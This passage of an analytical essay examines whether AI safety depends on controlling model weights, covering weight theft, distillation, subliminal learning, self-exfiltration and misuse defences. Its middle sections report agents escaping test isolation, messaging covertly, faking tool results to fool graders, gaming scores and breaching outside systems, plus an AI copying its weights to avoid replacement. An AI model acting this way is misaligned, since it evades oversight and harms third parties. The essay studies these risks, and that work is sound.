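The short list is weak evidence that theft is rare, because a state that had stolen a model would want to keep quiet, and the developer might not know or might prefer not to say. But assuming that many secret thefts have happened would be just as unwise.

### The announcements of 30 November 2026

Anthropic described its security work in unusual detail in an essay that Amodei published on 30 November 2026. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company delayed pre-training its next frontier model from November to January, partly to better protect its weights. It has built highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. It is also replacing other companies' software with its own, which would leave fewer outside suppliers for an attacker to exploit. More than 100 additional employees are moving to safety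 and security projects.

Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, but he disclosed that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. In a passage quoted in Birchtree's *AI thinks different*, he says the number is typical of what AI tools are finding across the industry. Most of these flaws may have had nothing to do with the weights, and the count doesn't show how many remain. But an attacker with a similar model could presumably have found some of them. Anyone who stole the weights of a model that is good at finding flaws could use it to attack other developers.

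Anthropic was using restricted clusters to protect its model weights and misuse classifiers, which detect harmful requests, to protect the service that customers use. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models because these classifiers were not good enough. Reports sometimes confuse that pause with the separate delay in training.

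In the same essay, Amodei wrote that whether someone can misuse a model "depends on what safeguards its developers put in place" (reported in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). This fits the sociotechnical view quite well, but only while the developer keeps control of the model.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, proposes shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people. 程 describes both companies as slowing down to strengthen weight security and alignment, but the specific measures to protect weights came from Anthropic. OpenAI had delayed training in September because, as Lotz reports, one of its internal models had got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

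Security at one company does not protect the others. Amodei put the gap between leading American developers at a few months, so a thief who failed at one could try another and get a model nearly as good. He put the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months, which a successful theft could close in an afternoon. This is one reason he wants laws that would bar developers from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match.

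### Research secrets and partial copies

Even if a developer protected its weights perfectly, a rival could reproduce the model's abilities by learning how the developer made it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up to the 2024 report, covers the techniques and design knowledge that drive progress in AI. A developer can keep its weights in a few secure places, but these insights are spread across code, documents, messages and employees' memories, and an employee can pass some of them on in a short conversation. RAND identifies 44 routes of attack and warns that leaks could erode a developer's lead and sometimes make dangerous capabilities easier to reach. Anthropic plans to move more of its research into secure environments for this reason.

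Someone who has only the insights must still pay for training. The insights are therefore less useful than weights to a criminal group, but perhaps more useful to a large rival, which could apply them to every model it trains afterwards.

A model's answers also contain information about its weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) worked out the final layer of two older OpenAI models from their responses, for less than $20 in fees. OpenAI then changed its service to make this harder. The final layer is a small part of a model, and the method did not reveal the deeper layers. A rival that wants the model's abilities doesn't need the original weights, because it can train different ones to give similar answers.

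### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Ordinary text shows the student only which word came next. A teacher can provide more, because it gives a probability for every word that might have come next, and the student's training tries to minimise

loss = − Σ *p*(word | teacher) × log *p*(word | student)

The sum runs over all possible words, and the loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Commercial services usually reveal only the words the model picked, so a rival has to train the student to imitate complete answers. These answers contain less information per word than the full probabilities, but the student can still learn how to approach a problem from a worked solution.

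Training a model on a stronger model's outputs can transfer a great deal of skill. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its much larger model R1. The fine-tuned model solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult American mathematics competition, against 79.8% for R1. DeepSeek also trained the same starting model by trial and error, using large-scale reinforcement learning, and that version solved only 47%. DeepSeek owned R1, so this example did not involve theft.

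In an earlier experiment, reported in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) had less success training open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the resulting models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's, but the models had mostly learned to imitate its style and improved little on tests of factual knowledge and programming. DeepSeek's student was a stronger model to begin with, and its training examples included long worked solutions. Distillation seems to work well when the student already has most of the necessary knowledge, but poorly for supplying knowledge it lacks.

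Companies now accuse each other of distilling on a very large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) treats illicit distillation as one of seven areas of harm, alongside cyberattacks and biological misuse. Qubit's *Anthropic* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports that the company accused people linked to the Chinese company Alibaba of using 151 million interactions with Claude between May and July 2026 to try to improve Alibaba's Qwen models. In February, Anthropic had attributed about 16 million interactions to three other Chinese developers. These figures come from a competitor's accusations, and the number of interactions does not show how much the student models learned.

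Distillation goes through the developer's own service, so the developer can hinder it by closing accounts, limiting how much each customer uses, or hiding the model's private reasoning. Filters also limit what a student model can learn. If Claude refuses questions about enhancing a virus, the student gets no worked answers on that subject. Like the filtering of training data, this works less well against exploit-writing, because AI companies sell the ordinary programming help that a student would learn from.

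Whoever trains the student also decides what safeguards it has, and may leave the teacher's refusals or cautious answers out of the training data.

### Subliminal learning

A student model may also pick up traits that do not appear in its training data in any form a person would recognise. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) call this subliminal learning. In one experiment, they instructed a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that was not a number and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

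Misalignment also passed from teacher to student. Cloud and colleagues took a model that had become broadly misaligned through training on insecure code, as in the experiment by Betley and colleagues, and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered out numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. A student model trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of a set of open questions, while students trained on numbers from ordinary models almost never did.

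The effect depended on the teacher and student having the same base model, meaning the weights from which both began. When Cloud and colleagues used numbers from a small OpenAI model to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models, the preference generally did not transfer. They also gave a mathematical argument for why a shared starting point matters. Suppose the teacher is the base model after one small training step, which changed its weights by Δ_teacher. The student starts from the same base and takes one small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, which changes its weights by Δ_student. Under the argument's assumptions:

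Δ_student · Δ_teacher ≥ 0

The dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists of changes and adding the results. Because this sum is never negative, the student does not move away from the teacher overall, and usually moves at least slightly towards it. This holds whatever the outputs are about, which is why a student can pick up a teacher's liking for owls from lists of numbers. The proof covers only one small training step, so it does not guarantee the effect over the many steps of ordinary training.

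This condition limits the danger from distilling a rival's model, since the two companies will usually have different base models. A misaligned teacher could still influence the student through the visible content of its answers, but the developer could look for that. Hidden transmission is more of a concern within a single company. If a developer uses one version of a model to write training data for another version built on the same base, a bad tendency could pass between them even if staff checked every example. The same could happen when someone fine-tunes an open-weight model on the outputs of another model derived from it.

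### Whether the weights are still the carrier

Distillation weakens the idea that a dangerous ability stays in one file until someone takes that file. It does not refute step 1 of the argument, because the student model stores what it learns in its own weights. Stealing the weights copies all of a model's abilities and tendencies at once. Distillation copies only some of the abilities, less reliably and at greater cost, while a rival can use research secrets to develop similar abilities from scratch. Security around the original weights does not prevent either method.

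Tendencies seem more closely tied to particular weights than abilities are. Hidden traits mostly failed to pass between models with different bases, whereas skill in mathematics can pass through ordinary written solutions. A rival might therefore get much of a model's skill without its alignment. This is a problem for step 5, because a developer could align its own model perfectly, keep its weights secure, and still help produce a capable model that nobody had aligned.

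## Self-directed copying and action beyond the developer's control

Theft and distillation require a person who wants the model, but a model might also transfer its own weights to computers its developer does not control. Researchers usually call this self-exfiltration. It is the most disputed version of step 3 because it requires the model to act against its developer.

Jan Leike, who then co-led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in a 2023 essay, *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability*, that researchers should pay special attention to whether a model could steal its own weights. They had already begun testing whether models could replicate themselves, help make biological weapons, persuade people and find security flaws. Leike's rule of thumb, which *Linkpost for Jan Leike on self exfiltration* quotes on the site LessWrong, is that a developer controls a model if it runs on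 the developer's servers. If it runs on someone else's, the developer may own it legally but still depend on people who ignore its requests or refuse to help. Leike thought an escape would probably be impossible to reverse, because files are easy to copy and it is very hard to find every copy.

### The chain of conditions

For a model to leave and stay out of reach, five things have to be true.

1. The model is disposed to leave, either for its own sake or because leaving helps with something else it is doing.
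2. It can reach its own weights.
3. It can move them to another computer before anyone stops the transfer.
4. It can obtain enough computing power to run, and the money to pay for it.
5. It can keep running while people try to shut it down.

The first condition is about a model's tendencies, and the others are about its capabilities. Whether a model meets the others also depends on the developer's security and on the companies that rent out computers, so a model might meet them at one company but not at another.

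A model has no special access to its own weights, which makes the second condition harder to meet. When a model works as an agent, one machine uses the weights to compute its output, and another usually carries out the commands in that output. An agent that takes over the machine running its commands still has to get into the one that holds the weights. Limits on outgoing data make the third condition harder to meet.

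The fourth and fifth conditions are in tension. A server that can hold a large model costs about $280,000 a year at an illustrative price of $32 an hour. A copy would have to earn or steal that much without drawing attention, and more to make and run further copies. A smaller model would be cheaper to run and easier to hide, but less able to meet the other conditions.

If a model had a 60% chance of meeting each condition once it had met the ones before, its chance of meeting all five would be:

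0.6^5 ≈ 0.08, or about 8%

A developer runs many thousands of agents, and at that success rate, the chance of at least one success in just 30 independent attempts would be about 91%. Real attempts are not independent, because a failed one may alert staff and a successful one may teach later agents what to do.

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) describes the later part of the chain. METR had introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" in 2023 for an agent's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adjust to obstacles. In the scenario, the first rogue agents may have escaped by themselves, or someone may have stolen or published their weights. The agents then earn money, buy computing power, spread across hidden groups of machines and grow in number. According to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*,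 a machine-written summary, METR thought authorities would probably find it impractical to shut these groups down. METR nevertheless gave low priority to a separate test threshold for replication and concentrated on general autonomy and adaptation. This seems sensible, because an agent that could run a hidden business for months would probably have most of the skills that replication requires.

### Tests of separate links

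No published test has taken a model through the whole sequence in real conditions, and running one would be reckless. Researchers test individual steps, usually on simulated services, and they normally instruct the model to attempt the task. Because of that instruction, a successful test shows that the model can copy itself but doesn't establish the first condition, that it would try to leave without being told to.

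In 2023, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues gave four agents 12 tasks related to replication in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. The agents completed only the easiest. A year later, Pan, Dai and colleagues made a much more dramatic claim in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They told two open-weight models to replicate themselves, and one model started a separate working copy in 50% of trials and the other in 90%. The models were already running on a machine that held their weights, outside any developer's security. They did not have to break into anything, pay for a server or survive a shutdown. They had to copy a file and start a program, which is a fairly ordinary task for a model that can operate a computer.

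*RepliBench* (2025), by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at AISI, divides replication into obtaining resources, getting the weights out, setting up a copy and keeping it running. It has 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, and many of the tasks use simulated versions of real services. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a more than 50% chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest versions of nine. The models could get weights past simple security but struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that lasted.

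The allowance of ten attempts makes a large difference. If the attempts are independent, a model needs only about a 7% chance of success on each to have an even chance within ten:

1 − (1 − 0.067)^10 ≈ 0.5

Allowing ten attempts is reasonable when testing what a model might be able to do, but a real developer could notice the first failure and end the run.

AISI later reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that success on its replication tests had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The increase is large enough to take seriously even though the tests are simplified. But the 60% is a success rate on separate tasks, not the chance of escape, which also depends on whether the model would try, how secure a leading developer is, and whether the model could complete every step in order.

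Some tests address the first condition. Willison's *OpenAI o1 system card* quotes results from December 2024 in which testers let OpenAI's o1 find memos describing it as misaligned and due for replacement. In 2% of cases, o1 tried to copy what it took to be its weights and overwrite the new model. The files were fake, so the result doesn't show whether o1 could have reached the real ones. The testers had also given o1 a strong reason to act, but nobody had told it to copy itself, and 2% is a high rate for something that might need to succeed only once.

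### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents through ExploitGym, the exploit-writing test, on isolated computers without direct internet access. It had switched off its misuse filters to measure the models' full ability. In its technical report, OpenAI describes how agents got around the isolation through previously unknown flaws in internal software and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. They obtained credentials, private code and some private data.

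Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found an unapproved way to leave each other messages. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

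The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how they would be graded. In each ExploitGym task, the agent must use a particular flaw to obtain a secret string, called a flag. Many agents worked out how to produce the flag without using the flaw, but their written reasoning shows that they expected a grader to read their records and reject the answer. OpenAI was not using such a grader, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flag they already had.

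Impossible tasks seem to have driven much of this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that could not succeed in the intended way kept going, and they were more likely to join the others the longer OpenAI let them reason.

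The agents went well beyond what OpenAI had authorised, but the published evidence does not suggest that they were trying to leave its servers for good. They used outside computers to improve a test score. Some of what they did also resembled persistence without copying weights. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access, so they could continue the intrusion after the earlier agents had stopped.

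The ending supports Leike's rule of thumb, though a developer that can switch a model off may not know that it should. Early on 12 July, most of the agents exchanging messages stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended them. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day, and OpenAI later shut down every task that used the research model, which it could do because the model was running on OpenAI's own machines. But OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July, 12 days after they had regained access to the internet. An internal team had noticed some of the same behaviour in late May, and staff who investigated an alert on 27 June advised that the test could continue.

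### Whether the weights left

OpenAI's accounts describe no transfer of weights to outside machines, though they do not explicitly rule one out. By 23 July the company had locked down the weights of the research model and related models, and six days later it found and shut down one more version. It moved these weights to restricted storage, removed other copies and began changing the encryption keys. In an update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model. These are reasonable precautions after a break-in and do not imply that a copy had escaped.

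*But have the weights left the server*, a LessWrong post written before the technical report, argues that OpenAI should have to demonstrate that no copy is running elsewhere, as should developers after every such incident. Several commenters thought an escape unlikely because developers usually keep the weights on separate, better-protected machines and limit how much data can leave them. Most were reasoning from general practice, without inside knowledge of OpenAI's network. The agents had also gained administrator access to a research cluster by 19 July. OpenAI says this cluster supported the virtual machines in which agents worked, which would put it among the machines that carry out commands rather than those that hold the weights.

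The independent investigation cannot settle the question, because its terms excluded the extent of the security breach and anything after 13 July. The records are also imperfect evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained tool results that agents had faked, apparently as small experiments in deceiving the grader. OpenAI says none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors receive. The two statements may concern different records, but outsiders cannot easily reconcile them. Wijk and colleagues also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of the material, and they acknowledge that they could not rule out deception by the model.

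The weights probably stayed at OpenAI. If so, the model caused harm through network access. It produced text, OpenAI's software turned the text into commands, and those commands reached other people's computers. The incident is good evidence that a model's tendencies matter, but it does not support the claim that the weights have to move before a model can cause harm outside its developer's systems. It fits step 4, in which an agent defeats safeguards without its weights moving, better than step 3.

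A model could also escape oversight without its weights leaving the building, by running extra copies of itself unsupervised on the developer's own machines. One commenter on the LessWrong post raised a version of this. METR has studied the risk inside four AI companies. According to a summary by Robert Wiblin, a podcast host, models at all four had the means, motive and opportunity to start "minimal rogue deployments". The METR researcher placed inside Anthropic found weaknesses in its permissions and monitoring, but he also found that the models were very bad at important parts of the process and could not yet do meaningful damage. A model that stays inside the company can skip the third condition in the chain because it uses the developer's computing power, but the developer can still cut that power once it notices.

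### Anthropic and AISI

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own past cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found that three models, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research prototype, had entered the real systems of three organisations. The tests should have taken place on fictional networks, but Anthropic said a "configuration error" had left the models connected to the internet (bne IntelliNews, *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*, 2026). The low rate of incidents does not show how often a model would attack a real target if it could, because most of the runs may have had no open connection.

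These agents did not need to defeat any barrier to get online. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that all three models mistakenly assumed they were still in a simulation. That makes their behaviour look less like misalignment, since an agent told to attack a company it believes is imaginary may carry out the attack even if the company is real. But Paganini adds that the models reacted differently from one another once there was evidence that the targets were real. The weights may explain some of that difference, but each model had a different exercise, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the weights.

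AISI's incident took place from 25 to 28 July, days after OpenAI's announcement. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' cybersecurity filters, so its agents did not break out of anything. In 122 runs with seven models, AISI counted 19 actions outside the scope of the test, across ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Some agents sent malicious files to real people, and some left behind accounts and materials that later agents could have used. AISI described one sequence by Mythos 5 as its clearest example of an agent behaving in a sustained and possibly deceptive way towards a real person without being specifically instructed to.

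According to AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026), the attempts failed and AISI knew of no real-world harm. AISI says it contained the incident within about an hour of discovery. The concentration of out-of-bounds runs in one model, Mythos 5, suggests that the weights made a difference. If AISI divided the runs evenly, each model had about 17, and roughly half of Mythos 5's went out of bounds. An uneven division would change that estimate, and a more skilled model may also find more ways to overstep.

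In these accounts of Anthropic's and AISI's incidents, as at OpenAI, the agents acted on the outside world through a connection. None of the accounts describes weights leaving a developer's machines.

### A fault in the model or in the setup

One reading of these events is that the models were at fault because they tended to ignore limits when a task became difficult. The other is that people were at fault because they built faulty systems, gave agents impossible tasks, switched off safeguards and failed to watch what happened.

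OpenAI found considerable evidence for the first reading in its own training records. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents began to probe their surroundings beyond what the task allowed more often. In one case, an agent used a flaw to reach the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents also increased during training. Other researchers deliberately produced a similar process to study how reward hacking changes a model's weights.

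OpenAI also tested the second reading by changing the system around a model. Using ChatGPT's harness and system prompt (its standing instructions) could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. The company had invested in software that monitors models' written reasoning but had not applied it to these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was studying its own products and described some of the experiments as preliminary, but the effect is very large for a change that leaves the weights unaltered.

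The hundredfold fall supports the sociotechnical critics less than it appears to. A system prompt works only because the model is disposed to follow it, just as the DeepSeek model usually allowed a shutdown when told to. A hundredfold fall might also be too small. If half of all agents had been willing to attack outside systems, it would still leave 50 willing agents in every 10,000, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands. One agent's discovery was enough to bring in hundreds of others.

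The agents' responses to each other also look more like a tendency that depends on the situation, including other agents' messages, than a fixed goal or a simple fault in the model. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing quickly joined in, but some refused. One wrote that the others' conduct was "clearly unethical" and took no part. Another objected and paused, then resumed after a fellow agent told it to go ahead.

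The developers' later changes suggest what they thought had gone wrong. OpenAI changed both the system and the training. It isolated agents more strictly, tightened access to model weights and required monitoring whenever its stronger models use tools in training or tests. It also began rewarding models for recognising a broken task and stopping, and built exercises that teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. Anthropic focused more on the test setup, which fits its explanation of the cause. It suspended all its cybersecurity tests on the day it detected possible internet access, and said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", although an outside partner was involved in the testing. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary, also mentions a temporary halt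 in training, stronger security and organisational changes.

OpenAI made both kinds of change, but that does not prove that both were at fault, because a cautious company might change everything it can after an incident. Still, either kind of change could plausibly have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The same agents would have done little harm in an environment they could not leave, and agents that gave up on impossible tasks would have had no reason to leave. The researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security alone will prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

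## Defences outside the model against human misuse

A person who misuses a model has to act on its output before anyone gets hurt, for example by sending an email, ordering materials or attacking a server. Others may be able to stop them at that point, and Narayanan and Kapoor think most protection belongs there. Their March 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, is the most direct challenge to step 5 of the argument as it applies to misuse.

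### The missing context

A phishing email tricks its recipient into giving away a password or opening a harmful file. In their own small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor found that language models could write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. But such an email may contain only a note that a project deadline is close and a request to click a link. The harmful part is the page behind the link, which the user never has to show the model. A marketing department might ask for a very similar message, so a developer could stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all.

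The user in this example makes an ordinary request rather than trying to get the model to break its rules. The model answers it properly, so better alignment would not help.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. They say that information on creating pathogens is already on the internet, and that the hard parts are obtaining materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the pathogen. Most of the questions a bioterrorist would need to ask are about synthetic biology in general, so a model that was certain never to help one would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. Their third example is disinformation. They cite research finding that true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did. Someone could ask an honest model for accurate news summaries and add the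 misleading context afterwards.

They make four recommendations:

1. Developers and others should put most defences against misuse at the places where attackers use a model's output. For phishing, these defences include email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses.
2. Anyone assessing a release should ask how much risk it adds to what existing models and other technology already make possible.
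3. Red teams, which test a model by playing the attacker, should stop asking whether people can misuse it, because the answer is always yes. They should find out what attackers will soon be able to do, so that others can prepare.
4. Outsiders should lead this testing. A developer that built the most powerful attack it could might discover a danger it had no way to fix, and would then have to admit that it was releasing the model anyway.

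Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about misuse, and they think its argument applies less strongly to accidents, bias and reward hacking. They don't call alignment useless. As an exception to their argument, they want models to refuse to make content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children.

They first listed non-consensual sexual images of adults as another exception, then corrected themselves because a model cannot verify consent. They added that many developers refuse to generate any nude images and that this trade-off is worthwhile, whereas refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify. This correction weakens their argument more than they seem to notice. If a blanket refusal can be worthwhile, the model's lack of context matters only when many people have a legitimate need for the same help. Few people need advice on making a particular virus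 more contagious, and a developer could give those researchers separate access. The model might still help terrorists with routine laboratory questions, but it could be made much less useful to them without refusing all bioengineering requests.

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied that Narayanan and Kapoor make some important points and some incorrect ones. He thinks some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it, that choosing between them takes skill, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The disagreement is narrower than the two titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions. The harder question is which misuses to address in the model and which outside it, and the harm from refusing too much is only one consideration.

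A developer can also supply some of the missing context. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) points out that users can easily fool a system that guesses their purpose from the request by making up a story. It proposes checking the user's identity or institution instead, so that a virologist at a known laboratory could get answers that an anonymous user could not. Narayanan and Kapoor favour monitoring for a similar reason. An analyst reviewing hundreds of requests from one account has far more context than a filter judging each request as it arrives.

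Step 3 implies that identity checks and account monitoring don't help once a person runs the weights on their own machine. The rival view then has to depend on downstream defences, such as email scanners or companies that screen DNA orders.

### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out how to measure what an open-weight model adds:

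marginal risk = risk with the open model − risk without it

Without the model, attackers would still have search engines, closed models and older software, so a model that only repeats what is on Wikipedia adds almost no risk. Kapoor and colleagues ask analysts to specify the attacker and the method, estimate the existing risk and describe the existing defences. They then ask analysts to look for evidence of added risk, consider how easily defenders could respond and state their assumptions. They compared seven earlier studies of misuse with this list and found six incomplete. They said the incomplete studies were not necessarily wrong, but were insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk.

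Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low. They knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with an open model, attackers had used automated tools for years, and defenders could use the same tools. They judged the risk to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but open image models let someone with no skill produce them on a laptop or phone. These models had already caused clear harm, and good defences seemed hard to find.

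The conclusion about software flaws may no longer hold. It was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. By 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was finding thousands of flaws. An open-weight model that could do the same would add a great deal of risk if nobody had repaired those flaws, but much less if most organisations had.

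The result therefore depends on the date of the comparison. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts the method but finds that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools. It adds that a comparison on the day of release cannot determine how much harm will follow, partly because people can keep fine-tuning the model and weaken its protections.

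### Preparing before a capability spreads

If a capability is going to spread anyway, society can try to make it less harmful. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, call this adaptation. They describe a chain from a capability's development, through its spread and use, to an initial harm and then wider effects. Filters, refusals and limits on release act on the first two links, while adaptation acts only on the later ones.

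Phishing is an example of misuse that a company could defend against without changing the model. It could make phishing harder to attempt by hiding its employees' contact details from strangers. It could make the emails less likely to succeed by training staff, installing software that warns of suspicious messages and limiting who can open sensitive files. It could also reduce the damage from a successful attack by keeping false documents on its servers, so that a thief could not be sure which ones to trust.

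Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement controls on models, which they expect to become less effective as training gets cheaper. By one estimate, the computing needed to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Each fall in price lets more developers build a given capability, and some of them will ignore the rules or live in countries that have none.

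Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that governments may be able to watch the few companies that can afford to train the most advanced models, but that preventing terrorism means restricting a fixed ability, such as helping a novice hack the power grid, which gets cheaper every year. She says that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later. A government that tried to stop the spread indefinitely would have to monitor more and more people and would still become less effective.

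Toner proposes to use what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between the first model with a dangerous ability and the point when bad actors can easily get one. In that time, governments could help operators of power and water systems improve their security, build up the capacity to make vaccines quickly, stockpile protective equipment and expand disease monitoring. She offers these as a sketch, since she is not an expert in either field. The plan works only if:

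time before the capability spreads ≥ time defenders need

If open-weight models trail closed ones by only three months, a browser maker might still fix its browser's worst flaws in time, though many users would install the fix late. A country could hardly build a new vaccine production system that quickly. Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short, particularly if AI advances very quickly, and she supports modest delays in release to lengthen it. If somebody steals the weights and publishes them, the buffer almost disappears. The defences she proposes are outside the model, but they depend on someone controlling the weights until they are in place.

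Kapoor and Narayanan draw a different lesson from the short lag. Their later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, defends their view of AI as a normal technology. It argues that if restricting models gains only a few months, the urgent task is to build resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They call restrictions brittle because protection depends on a single barrier, which a cheaper way of training models could remove.

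They also acknowledge two weaknesses in their proposal. Schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended today and will be at real risk. Resilience also requires many agencies and organisations to act together, which the American government has not been good at. The second weakness seems serious, because a developer can withhold a model with one decision, while thousands of hospitals must each find the money and staff to update their software. Narayanan and Kapoor had already conceded in 2024 that downstream defences place a great burden on the rest of society. For instance, everyone now has to judge images and videos differently because any of them could be fake.

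### Attack and defence

Advocates of open-weight models claimed in their July 2026 letter that wide access to capable models helps defenders more than attackers. The best support for this comes from computer security. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools for finding flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years, and that anyone could download them. After a painful period when 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites, defenders gained a great deal because they had deeper access to their own systems and could repair the flaws they found.

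In his statement for Anthropic, Amodei worries that biology will be different. He thinks a sufficiently capable model might let someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, but defending against it would take years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines. He gives no evidence that a model can do this.

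He seems right about the speed of defence, even if his fear about attackers turns out to be exaggerated. A software company that finds a flaw can send a fix to every customer, but a scientist who discovers that a dangerous virus is possible has not protected anybody from it, and telling people about it might make matters worse.

| | Phishing | Engineered pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Main downstream defences | Email scanners, lists of malicious sites, staff training | Screening of DNA orders, control of materials, disease monitoring, vaccines |
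| Cost | Mostly additions to software that organisations already run | Large public spending on supplies, factories and monitoring that may go unused for years |
| Speed | An email provider can update its filter for all users at once | Suppliers can screen orders immediately, but vaccines take months or years to develop and distribute |
| Coverage | A few large providers handle much of the world's email | Suppliers in many countries would have to take part, and health systems vary widely |
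| One failure | Usually a limited loss, occasionally a major breach | Possibly an outbreak that spreads across borders |

AI may improve detection in both columns. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) argues for defensive models that learn what normal activity looks like and flag departures from it, including phishing emails and malicious DNA designs. But a detector that is good enough for email may not be good enough for DNA. Suppose a scanner stops 99.9% of a million phishing emails. A thousand get through, many of the recipients ignore them, and the scanner's owner learns from the ones that worked. Now suppose a screening system stops 95% of attempts to order dangerous DNA, and 20 groups try. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is:

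1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64, or 64%

A group that gets past screening would still have to make and spread the pathogen. If each of these later steps is very difficult, imperfect screening may be enough. The danger from a model therefore depends heavily on how much it helps with laboratory work.

### A trial with novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help novices do laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions or human help. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the ordinary internet and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google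 DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous content.

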